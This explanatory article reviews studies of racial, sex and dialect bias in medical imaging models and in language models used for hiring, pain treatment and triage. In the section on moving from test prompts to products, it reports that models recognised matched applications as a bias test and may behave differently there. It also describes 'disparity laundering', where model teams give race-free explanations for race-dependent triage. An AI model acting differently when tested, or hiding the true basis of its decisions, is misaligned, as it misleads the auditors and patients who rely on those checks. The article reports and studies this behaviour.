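Some recent models learn from pairs of X-rays and written reports instead of a fixed list of diseases. Yang, Liu and colleagues tested one called CheXzero, which can answer questions such as whether a patient has pneumonia. On 666 Stanford images, it was at least as accurate as three radiologists on three conditions, but its rates of missed illness differed more between groups than theirs did. Radiologists rather than software provided the "correct" answers, which removes one source of error in the earlier studies.

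The comparison still has weaknesses. If the 666 images had the same mix of patients as the full dataset, only about 36 came from Black patients. Other radiologists supplied the correct answers, so the radiologists' measured errors would not include any bias that all radiologists share.

A larger test used 39,053 images from Spain. For 31 of the 48 findings, the rate of missed cases differed by more than 5 percentage points between women and men. For 45 of the 48, it differed by more than 20 points between the youngest adults and people over 80. The age gap was 100 points for one finding, a breathing tube in the neck, which probably means one age group had very few cases.

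Other researchers look for shortcuts before they train a model. *Data AUDIT* (2023) introduced a test that scores an attribute of an image on utility and detectability. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis. In the ruler example, knowing whether there was a ruler would remove about 40% of the uncertainty about whether a growth was malignant. Detectability measures how easily a model can find the attribute in the image. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut.

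*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) extended the method to text and other kinds of data in a tool called G-AUDIT, from researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA. In a set of medical images, the greatest risks came from the image's height and width and the year of collection, the Jerusalem Post reported in August 2026. In a set of health records, a doctor's specialty posed a greater risk than the patient's race or sex for several tasks. An audit limited to race and sex would have missed these attributes. G-AUDIT, too, is limited, because it can assess only attributes that someone has recorded.

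Detection tools also disagree. *SHORTKIT-ML*, published in 2026, combines 13 detection methods. Among Stanford patients with the same diagnosis, an average of 6.3 methods detected information about race. But three of the 13 always report a problem, and without them the average was 3.3 out of 10. A hospital that ran only one method could therefore find a problem or not, depending on which method it chose.

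New training methods try to avoid levelling down. *Drop the shortcuts* altered the training images, which made race harder to detect and improved fairness. *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification* (Zhang, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) introduced CMAC-MMD, a method that trains a model to be similarly certain of its diagnoses across combinations of age, sex and race. Doctors do not need to enter those details when they use the model.

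In skin images, the gap between groups in the true positive rate fell from 50 to 26 percentage points, while AUC rose from 0.94 to 0.97, according to Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026). For glaucoma, an eye disease, the gap fell from 41 to 31 points and AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.72. The results appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026.

These figures show that narrowing the gap need not reduce overall accuracy. Some groups' results may still have worsened, because AUC for all patients can rise even when that happens. A gap of 26 points is also still very large. For example, if the model found 90% of skin cancers in the group with the best results, it would find only 64% in the group with the worst.

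### From research models to hospitals

A commercial product may perform better or worse than these research models. Its maker may have used more varied images or more accurate labels, and a radiologist may catch its mistakes. But a company cannot tell from its own tests how the product will perform at every hospital. Yang, Zhang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the FDA did not require companies to validate such models on outside data.

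Detection software for tuberculosis is closer to everyday use. *The Case for Local AI Development* (2026) examines systems for finding tuberculosis and silicosis, a lung disease caused by silica dust, in former miners in Southern Africa. It argues that internationally developed systems become less accurate when patients or equipment differ from those in the training data, and that this often harms marginalised groups most. A former miner may have lung scars that are rare in the data used to train a system elsewhere. Developers could add miners' X-rays to the training data, and clinics could check the system's results against laboratory tests for tuberculosis, which do not depend on interpreting an X-ray.

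## Language models that respond to names and dialect

Employers can use language models to assess job applicants, and people ask the models for advice about health, pay and the law. A model can treat people differently without any record of their race or sex, because a name or a dialect may suggest either. In 2024 researchers reported that models linked speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and more criminal convictions than speakers of standard English. In 2026 a large test found no reliable difference in how newer models treated applications that differed only in the name.

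### How a model learns associations

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, much of it from the web. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to whichever word actually came next. Suppose the words "the nurse said that" appear 100 times, followed by "she" 90 times and "he" 10 times. If the model gives "she" a probability of q, its average error is:

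average error = −0.9 × log q − 0.1 × log(1 − q)

This is lowest when q is 0.9, so the model learns to repeat the pattern in the text. It learns grammar and facts in the same way, and nothing in this stage separates a fact from a stereotype. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, cite earlier research on simpler models that learned only which words tend to appear together. Those models showed associations much like the ones psychologists measure in people. But a model's associations do not always follow its training text so directly. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, reports that in an older model trained on hospital notes, 21 of 32 significant associations ran in the opposite direction to the word counts in the notes.

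Developers then usually train the model on human feedback. People compare several answers to the same request, and further training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Raters will mark down an answer that calls an ethnic group lazy, but they have no reason to object to one that suggests a slightly worse job for someone who writes in dialect, because that answer looks unremarkable on its own.

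Later training reduces some open prejudice. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models without later training favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with it did.

### The same content in two dialects

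Linguists sometimes play people recordings in two dialects and ask them to judge the speakers. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted this experiment for language models, using 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE), a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and a translation of each into standard American English. For example, "I be so happy" at the start of one tweet became "I am so happy".

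The researchers put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability of adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent" coming next. This is a counterfactual test with dialect as the marker, since the prompt contained no other indication of the speaker's race. A second version with unrelated tweets in each dialect gave similar results. The team tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4.

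The adjectives came from studies, beginning in 1933, that asked Americans to pick words describing ethnic groups. The models' strongest associations with African American English (AAE) were more negative than any those studies had recorded about African Americans. But when the researchers asked the models about African Americans directly, most gave more positive adjectives than participants in any of the studies had.

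Dialect also affected the models' decisions. They linked African American English (AAE) most strongly with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for AAE and 62.1% for standard English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for AAE and 22.8% for standard English.

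The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text containing errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing could not adequately explain these results. Tweets with more features of African American English drew stronger stereotypes from the models.

The team compared GPT3, which was trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT3.5 to see what the feedback had changed. The study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the five strongest associations for both models and for GPT4.

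| Model | Asked about African Americans | Given text in AAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT3, no human feedback | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT3.5, human feedback | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT4, human feedback | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

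On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the average for direct questions rose from about −0.2 in GPT3 to 1.0 in GPT3.5. The average for dialect hardly changed, from −1.1 to −1.0, likely because common feedback datasets contained no examples that would train a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

Hofmann and colleagues also warn that models trained on feedback show stronger hidden prejudice. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the small increase from GPT3 to GPT3.5 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). The gap between open and hidden prejudice widened because the open answers improved. The evidence on model size is clearer. Larger models processed AAE better but had stronger stereotypes about its speakers.

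The models tested are now several generations old, and courts do not decide murder cases from tweets, as the models were asked to do. The study still shows that a model can improve greatly on questions about race while its response to a marker of race stays the same.

### Hidden associations in models that pass bias tests

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split without using dialect. GPT-4 did well on standard tests of open bias. For instance, when a question about two people gave too little information to choose between them, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. The researchers then tested GPT-4 and seven other models trained on human feedback with a word association test adapted from one that psychologists use on people.

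In one version, the model must write "girl" or "boy" next to each of 14 school subjects. The score is:

score = share of "girl" subjects that are humanities + share of "boy" subjects that are sciences − 1

In one run, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" with five sciences and two humanities subjects. This scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43, where 0 means no association and 1 means a complete one. In another run, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", which scores 1.

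Across the eight models, the team found associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The two exceptions were Asian and Hispanic names. The association with sexual orientation favoured gay people. A high score does not necessarily mean a strong association, because the test forces a choice. If a model always picks the more likely word, a preference of 51% to 49% on every item gives the same score as one of 99% to 1%.

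The researchers therefore also tested decisions. They had models write profiles of two people and assign them different roles, such as leading a workshop on weddings or one on management. The models tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop and Ben the management workshop. They made biased decisions for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though the effects were weaker than in the word test. GPT-4 showed less bias when it assessed one person at a time with a yes or no.

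The question format alone can produce this difference. Suppose a model internally scores Ben 8.0 and Julia 7.9 for management, and approves anyone above 5. It will approve both, so a yes-or-no test will show no gap. If it has to choose one, it will pick Ben every time. The second result is more alarming, but both come from the same 0.1-point difference in scores.

GPT-4's decisions tended to be more biased when its word associations were stronger. However, the model completed both tasks in a single prompt, so its answers to the first may have influenced its answers to the second. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that their decision tasks closely resemble the word test, which limits what the results show about ordinary use.

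Apsel and Jones repeated the word test on models available in 2025, using 15 of the stereotypes. They ran it with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering.

| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
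| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The associations persisted in newer models, but reasoning reduced them sharply in two of the four model families. The GPT figures come from two different models, so reasoning may not explain all of that drop. For Claude, the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, which is better evidence that reasoning reduces the associations.

Reasoning weakened the models' stereotypes but not their other associations. The word "cause" often appears near bad things and "restore" near good ones, and the models made these associations whether or not they reasoned. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may bring in social values from later training, which would explain why it affected only stereotypes. They caution that a lower score could mean only that the model does better on this test.

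### Names on job applications

Researchers have most often tested language models by changing the name on an application or a request for advice. The results are mixed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) summarises several studies that found differences between groups. One study used 42 prompt templates and found that models gave less favourable advice for names associated with racial minorities and women, and the least favourable for names associated with Black women. Another used 750,000 prompts and found that hiring and salary recommendations favoured White women's names.

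*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports that Tamkin and colleagues (2023) and Gaebler and colleagues (2024) found that models favoured women and minorities. Gao and colleagues (2026) found that the direction of the gap reversed between older and newer models. These studies used different models, names and questions, so comparing them cannot show which of these differences explains their differing results.

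Vohra and Ravikiran tried to isolate one possible cause, the question format. In Lukk (2026), models assessing appeals for charity favoured minority applicants when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalised some of those applicants when they ranked appeals side by side. To test whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage, Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They specified their main test before collecting the data.

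For each of three fields, the study took 12 profiles from *AgentFairBench* (2026), a public set of test cases, and combined each with 40 names chosen to suggest a race and sex. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, or ranked it in a group of four. For each field and format, the study compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants separately with White applicants, and women with men. None of these 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

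The estimates were also small. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the overall rate was 56%. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than White applicants' on the five-point scale, about half the advantage Lukk had found for charity appeals. The ratings difference would have counted as significant if it had been the only one tested, and lending showed a similar difference, so a slight preference for Black names in ratings remains possible.

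To check whether their test could have missed a real difference, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in their data. They recovered the larger gaps accurately but could not reliably detect the smallest. After adding more hiring rankings, they could rule out a penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 places, or about one place lost in every 19 rankings. In lending and triage, they could not rule out a penalty as large as Lukk's.

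Their test also differed from Lukk's in allowing ties. When four applications were identical apart from the names, the models ranked them equal every time. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties were not a special response to race. The researchers had to mix applications of different quality and rotate the names among them to get useful rankings. A forced choice between identical applications might still have shown a preference, as in the example of Ben and Julia.

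Being listed first among four applications raised an applicant's ranking by 0.11 places on average. This was about twice the largest effect of race or sex in the rankings, although the data are not sufficient to show which effect was really larger. Switching between rating and ranking made almost no difference to the gap between Black and White applicants, but Young and Matthews describe this study as finding that the switch had an effect comparable to that of demographics. The evidence that format matters comes from the charity appeals and from the decision tests by Bai and colleagues.

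Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a false racial gap. In a smaller test of reworded instructions, Black names appeared to lower ratings by 0.32 points, but the schedule had paired those names with weaker applications more often. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01 points.

### Different markers, different conclusions

Names are only one marker of race, and a model may react differently to others. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four markers using 14.8 million prompts. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer was breaking the law, and the right answer never depended on race or sex. The researchers also asked the three models to guess each user's race. The table shows how often two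 of the models guessed "Black" when the marker was meant to suggest that the user was Black.

| Marker | How the prompt conveyed it | Llama-3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | A stored note describing the user as Black | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Name | A stored note giving a name such as Tyrone | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Dialect | The request rewritten in AAE | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Chat history | Earlier conversations of a Black user | Below 2% | Below 2% |

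The choice of marker often changed the conclusion. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least one marker showed Black users doing better while another showed them doing worse. Markers of sex also gave opposite results in eight of the nine. A researcher who used only one marker would have disagreed with the majority of markers about the direction of the racial gap 32% of the time.

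One reason is that some markers are weak. Suppose a model suggests a salary $1,000 lower whenever it identifies a user as Black, and a name leads it to make that identification 10% of the time. The average gap in a name test will be only $100, which a small study could easily miss. An explicit label would reveal nearly the full $1,000. However, a label may prompt the careful answers that human feedback encourages. Young and Matthews raised this possibility, although neither labels nor names produced a clear gap in their tests on patient cases.

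Markers also carry information besides race. A name can suggest social class, a chat history changes the length and topic of the prompt, and dialect changes the wording of the request. The third model, OLMo2-7B, never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three. It was probably responding to the wording without any link to race, although the result would be the same for someone who writes in AAE.

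With names, Tonneau and colleagues mostly found little or no average difference between Black and White users, consistent with Vohra and Ravikiran's result. Dialect more often produced a gap, and in six of the nine combinations its effect ran opposite to that of most other markers. A model that passes a name test may still treat people differently because of how they write, but the newer results do not show that AAE always puts a user at a disadvantage.

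### From test prompts to products

None of these studies tested a hiring product in use. The researchers mostly sent short, fixed prompts directly to the models and required them to answer with a single word or number. A vendor might add long instructions, let the model reason, or combine its answer with other scores. Tonneau and colleagues warn that even the public version of a chatbot may behave differently from the same model in their tests, because its developer adds instructions and filters.

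Models may also respond differently when a prompt looks like a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what a set of near-identical applications was for, the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, compared with 2% for the mixed applications. An employer that checks its software with obviously matched applications could therefore find less bias than its real applicants face.

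A better check would use the employer's own instructions and real mixes of applications, vary both names and writing style, and rotate the order of the candidates. Deleting names from résumés would not be enough. Young and Matthews cite research showing that models can detect demographic identity from the remaining text.

Even this check would miss a model that gives too much weight to something one group is more likely to have, such as an unbroken employment record. Detecting this bias requires the selection rates of real applicants for each job, as in the pymetrics study.

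## Language models that triage and advise on patients

Health services use language models to answer doctors' questions, write up visits and summarise long records. Researchers are testing them for triage, which means deciding how urgently each patient needs care. In 2025 a large test found that models sometimes changed their medical advice when only the description of the patient changed. Tests in 2026 found little or no difference by race in how models treat pain, and a small difference in triage that favoured Black patients.

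Paperwork takes more staff time than any other task in health and long-term care, and an electronic record can span decades, according to Rickman's *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025). A model can turn a recording of a visit into notes or summarize a long file in a paragraph. Other products give advice, such as OpenEvidence, which bases its answers on medical literature. Tens of thousands of US doctors use it daily, according to *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI*. Some hospitals run models on their own computers to keep records private. Developers are also building systems in which several models exchange responses about a patient before giving an answer.

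### The same patient with 32 descriptions

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). Each case's medical details stayed the same, making this a counterfactual test with the patient's background as the marker.

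The models recommended urgent care, invasive treatment or a mental health assessment more often when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and often suggested only basic tests or none for other patients. These differences remained after statistical correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers concluded that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported gaps of this size, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025).

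The most quoted result is that models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, but accounts differ on what that rate is compared with. Healthcare Innovation reports it as more often "than clinically indicated", while *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* compares these patients with other groups. Only the first version would mean that the models departed from doctors' judgement.

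The race differences in triage were probably much smaller. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study with 500 cases, reported results for each question separately. Urgency scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were only 0.015 to 0.018 higher for Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients than for patients with no description. The largest gaps were in mental health, where GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend an assessment for a homeless patient.

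The OpenEvidence study found the same split in a product that doctors use. Its researchers ran 100 of these emergency cases with 20 patient labels. The program's recommendations for triage, tests and treatment were consistent across labels, but it recommended mental health screening for 9% of patients with no label, compared with 22–24% of transgender patients, 47% of Black transgender women and 78–87% of homeless patients.

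A yes-or-no question can turn a modest difference in estimated risk into a very large difference in advice. Suppose a model puts the chance of a mental health problem at 20% for a patient with no label and 35% for a homeless patient, and recommends screening above 30%. It will recommend screening for every homeless patient and none of the others. Mental illness is more common among homeless people, so some increase may be reasonable. But a patient who comes in with chest pain may not want a psychiatric assessment, and a doctor who reads the recommendation may take the pain less seriously. The difference in scans by income is harder to defend, because income does not affect whether a scan is medically necessary.

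### Gender in summaries of care records

A summary can also be biased without recommending anything. Rickman tested this on social workers' descriptions of 617 older people receiving care from a London council. He used a language model to make a second version of each description with the person's gender changed, and kept only pairs that matched sentence by sentence in length. Four models then summarised both versions. Two dated from 2019, and the others were Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, both released in 2024.

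Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women, but Gemma showed many, even though the men and women in its source texts had identical needs.

| Terms in Gemma's summaries | Summaries about men | Summaries about women |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 15,065 | 14,391 |
| Mental health terms | 3,623 | 3,351 |
| "unable" | 373 | 276 |
| "complex" | 167 | 105 |
| "disabled" | 18 | 1 |
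| "text" | 2,726 | 5,042 |

The last row reflects a difference in how summaries began. Gemma often opened a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the man. In one pair of summaries based on the same notes, Gemma described the man as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" and wrote of the woman that "despite her limitations, she is independent".

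The total number of physical health terms differed by only about 5%, so most pairs of summaries were probably similar. But a single omission can still matter. In one pair, the man's summary mentioned a serious fall and a broken bone in his neck, while the woman's referred only to her situation and healthcare needs. Rickman found only 18 invented medical terms in about 1.6 million checks, so the gaps came mainly from the models leaving out women's problems.

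Rickman considered three programs that score how positive a text is, and one of them gave different scores to the original descriptions when only the gender differed. An auditor who used that program would have wrongly attributed the program's bias to the summarising models.

Councils allocate care by need, so a manager who reads that a woman is coping may give her less help than a man with the same problems. The study did not test this, because nobody used the summaries to make decisions. It also used small models and descriptions of no more than 500 words, much shorter than a full care record.

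### Pain treatment by race and sex

Doctors in the United States have long undertreated pain in patients from racial and ethnic minorities. In one study that Young and Matthews cite, half of a sample of White medical students and junior doctors held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people. Those who held these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower. A language model could have learned the same bias from medical text, and early tests of GPT-2 and GPT-3 found that the pain treatment they recommended differed by the patient's race and gender.

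Young and Matthews tested 17 newer models in November 2026. They ran some with more than one group of settings, such as reasoning switched on or off, which made 24 configurations in total. Most configurations answered 50 cases written by a clinician, and all answered six cases prepared by the researchers. Each case appeared with eight patient identities, combining four races and two sexes, which were either stated or suggested by a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid, a strong painkiller. In the clinician's cases, they also chose between a low and a high dose.

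The researchers compared every other identity with a White man in the same case. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole set. Six did under a more lenient correction within each configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. With reasoning turned on, for instance, a DeepSeek model offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men. The largest gap in pain ratings on the clinician's cases was 0.17 points out of 10.

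The figure of 1,386 overstates the evidence somewhat, because 672 of those comparisons used the six prepared cases. Even a gap in the same direction in all six cases gives a p-value of 2/2⁶, or 0.031, which is too high to remain significant after the correction. The finding therefore depends on the other 714 comparisons.

The choice of model affected the recommended dose far more than the patient's identity did. When the patient was a White man, Gemma 3 recommended the high dose in 6% of answers and Llama 3.2 in 93%. The clinician who wrote the cases had recommended the low dose in all 50. Gemma 3 gave the high dose 6% of the time when run in a compressed form on the researchers' own computer, but 31% of the time when run at higher precision through an online service. A hospital that relies on someone else's audit would need to know that the audit covered the same model with the same settings.

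Small choices in the test could also have changed the result. In a pilot, the case included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time. A test built on those cases would have found no bias in those two models because they made no assessment. Later, Gemma 3 appeared to rate everyone else's pain higher than White men's, but most of that gap came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. The other identities' pain ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than those of the other White man, Todd Walsh.

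### What the opioid results leave open

In 237 of 238 comparisons on the clinician's cases, the researchers could rule out a difference in pain ratings of more than a quarter of a point. They were much less certain about opioids. On the six prepared cases, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a patient received a strong opioid. On the clinician's 50 cases, most gaps were probably below 10 points, but the largest could have been as large as 16 points, which would mean 16 more patients in every 100 went without an opioid.

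The number of cases limits the precision. If the gap between two identities varies from case to case with a standard deviation of s, then over n cases:

standard error of the average gap = s ÷ √n

Suppose s is 30 percentage points. With six cases, the standard error is 12 points, so the true gap could be more than 20 points from the measured one. With 50 cases, the standard error is about 4 points, and the true gap could still be about 8 points higher or lower. Asking a model about the same case many more times would not remove this uncertainty, because the next patient may have a different condition.

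The cases were also fairly clear-cut. An opioid was the recommended answer in all 50, and nine of the 17 configurations tested on them offered one to at least 95% of White men. Bias among human doctors may matter most where the right treatment is uncertain, and these cases could not test models under that uncertainty. An earlier test of GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real cases, which Young and Matthews cite, also found no effect of race or sex on pain ratings or opioid advice, but it did not report the smallest gap it could have detected.

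### The noise floor

Language models generate text partly at random, so a model can give two answers to the same question. The noise floor is how often a model's answer changes when the request stays the same. In the six prepared cases, Gemma 3's answers about a strong opioid differed in 17.9% of pairs of identical requests. When the two requests differed in the patient's race or sex, the answers differed in 19.3% of pairs. An auditor who measured only the second figure might have reported that a patient's identity affects almost one in five opioid decisions.

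Bellibatlu and colleagues, whose research Young and Matthews summarise, found noise floors ranging from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. One model changed its answer in 2.2% of repeated requests about moving a patient to intensive care, and in 17.9% of those about caution with controlled drugs.

If changing a patient's race alters an answer no more often than repeating the request does, the auditor has no grounds for blaming race. But a result at the noise floor does not prove that the model is fair. Suppose a model recommends an opioid with probability p for patient A and q for patient B. The chance that its answers for the two patients differ is:

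chance of different answers = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

For two identical requests about patient A, q equals p and the chance is 2p(1 − p). The table shows the results if the model recommends an opioid 90% of the time for patient A and 80% of the time for patient B.

| Pair of requests | Chance of different answers |
|---|---|
| Patient A twice | 18% |
| Patient B twice | 32% |
| Patient A and patient B | 26% |

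The average noise floor is 25%, and a real gap of 10 percentage points raises the rate of changed answers by just one point. In general the increase is the square of the gap, (p − q)², which is tiny for gaps of ordinary size. The direction of the changes is much more informative, because random changes cancel out over many pairs and leave any consistent preference visible. Patient A alone gets the opioid in 18% of pairs and patient B alone in 8%, a difference equal to the full 10-point gap.

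*EQUITRIAGE*, an earlier study by Young and Matthews (2026), found that changing a patient's gender altered the triage decisions of five commercial models in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases. Those rates overlap with the noise floors that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured on other tasks, so they are little evidence of bias on their own. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) cites a more useful result from the same study, that the changes went one way about twice as often as the other. Chance alone would rarely produce that imbalance over many cases.

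For pain, the newer study, by Young and Matthews, found no consistent difference between women and men. But *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, which evaluated three Chinese models, found that one of them, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication. Both results can be right, because Young and Matthews tested other versions of Qwen with different cases.

### Stigmatising words in medical notes

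Doctors' notes sometimes express doubt about patients or blame them. A note may say that a patient "is insisting" his pain is still a 10, rather than that he "still has 10/10 pain". Earlier studies found that doctors who read notes with the doubting or blaming language recommend less treatment. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do the same.

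Clinical experts wrote a neutral description of a patient with each of four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) and fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain. The researchers then changed up to 21 words, phrases or sentences to doubt, blame or insult the patient. They kept test results and vital signs the same, and gave each description 128 combinations of name, age, sex, race or other personal details. Nine models chose from four treatment options. The most dismissive option scored 0, the two intermediate options each scored 50, and the most extensive scored 100.

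All nine models recommended less care when the notes contained stigmatising language. A single sentence changed their recommendations, and each additional one increased the effect. Sentences that cast doubt on the patient's symptoms reduced recommended treatment the most. Recommended care fell furthest for the fibromyalgia patient, possibly because no blood test or scan can confirm the condition and the models had little other evidence to use. The wording affected recommendations far more than the patient's race, sex, age or name did.

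The researchers tried two fixes on the model with the largest effect for each condition. Having the model reason for longer before it answered reduced the effect but did not remove it. Having it first rewrite the note in neutral language helped less, which suggests that it did not recognise all the wording that influenced it.

Some of the substitutions may have changed the facts as well as the tone. One neutral note had "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" where its counterpart had "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early". A careful doctor might respond differently to "frequently" and "sometimes". The highest scores also went to the most extensive care, which is not always best for the patient. But these objections apply less to phrases such as "is insisting", which add no medical information.

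A counterfactual test that changes only a patient's race will miss this problem. Suppose a doubting phrase lowers a patient's chance of a strong painkiller from 60% to 40%, and doctors use such phrases in 20% of notes about one group and 10% of notes about another. The first group will get the painkiller 56% of the time and the second 58%, even though the model ignores race. As with the pulse oximeter, the bias enters before the software receives the information. To find it, hospitals would have to compare how their staff write about different patients.

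### Teams of models

Developers hope that several models working together will correct one another's mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested whether working together also removes differences between racial groups. They turned 120 real emergency department records into short descriptions and made versions of each that differed only in the patient's race. Each team had five copies of one model acting as doctors.

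The copies first assessed the patient separately, then revised their answers over two rounds after reading some of the others' decisions. A final request to a model combined the five answers into one. The triage scale ran from 1, the most urgent, to 5. The researchers combined five models with four designs, for 20 kinds of team. The table's last column shows how much more urgent the final triage level was for the Black version of a patient than for the White version.

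| Design | What each copy could read | Average gap, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pool | The answers of all four others | 0.025 to 0.069 of a level |
| Ring | The answers of two neighbours | 0.019 to 0.058 |
| Chain | The answer of the copy before it | 0.039 to 0.064 |
| Hub | One copy read all the others, which read only that copy | 0.025 to 0.050 |

All 20 teams gave Black patients slightly more urgent triage. The largest gap, 0.069 of a level, came from a Mistral model in a shared pool. Over 360 pairs of decisions, the Black version of the patient got the more urgent level 35 times and the White version 10 times, which gives a gap of (35 − 10)/360 = 0.069. In the other 315 pairs, both versions got the same level.

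The models already favoured the Black version before any discussion. Llama's separate answers differed by race in 110 comparisons, and in 99 of them the Black patient got the more urgent level. Random variation would have split these differences about evenly. The 20 teams' results are not independent, since the teams all assessed the same 120 patients and the models probably learned from similar text. But the researchers ran each team three times, and the gap favoured Black patients in 57 of the 60 runs and was zero in the other three.

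The gap was small compared with the models' ordinary mistakes. On patients whose triage level the hospital had recorded, the teams were off by 0.7 to 1 level on average. No design was consistently best. Discussion made the gap larger in some teams and smaller in others, and almost every model had a different worst design.

### Why removing race at the last step failed

Wang and colleagues first tried to correct the final decision. They told the model that combined the answers to ignore race, and in a separate test removed every mention of race from the description it received. Neither changed the gap in any team by more than about 0.02 of a level, and some gaps grew.

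The correction came too late because the earlier answers already differed. Suppose the five copies assess two versions of the same patient.

| | Black version | White version |
|---|---|---|
| Separate answers | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| After discussion | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Final level, with race removed from the description | 2 | 3 |

The last step receives five 2s in one case and five 3s in the other, so it can treat both sets fairly and still give the two patients different levels. One of the study's real cases followed this pattern. Three of the five copies rated the version with a Black patient a level more urgent, and the other two changed their answers to match during the discussion, which removed the only disagreement that might have warned someone of a problem.

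Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the disparity either. In a separate test with written reasons, the final level differed by race in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the nearly 2,000 explanations behind those pairs mentioned race. The researchers call this "disparity laundering" because each decision looks reasonable on its own, and the difference appears only when someone compares the two versions of the patient.

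Asking every copy to recognise and set aside stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 teams. The instruction mentioned race and warned of unfair treatment, which may have drawn the models' attention to the patient's race, although the study did not test this.

### Comparing versions of the patient inside the team

A more successful approach was to give each copy of the model a different version of the patient, described as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, or with no race stated. The copies then discussed the case, and the last step used the version with no race stated. When every copy could read all the others' answers in a shared pool, the gap fell by 67% to 94% in all five models.

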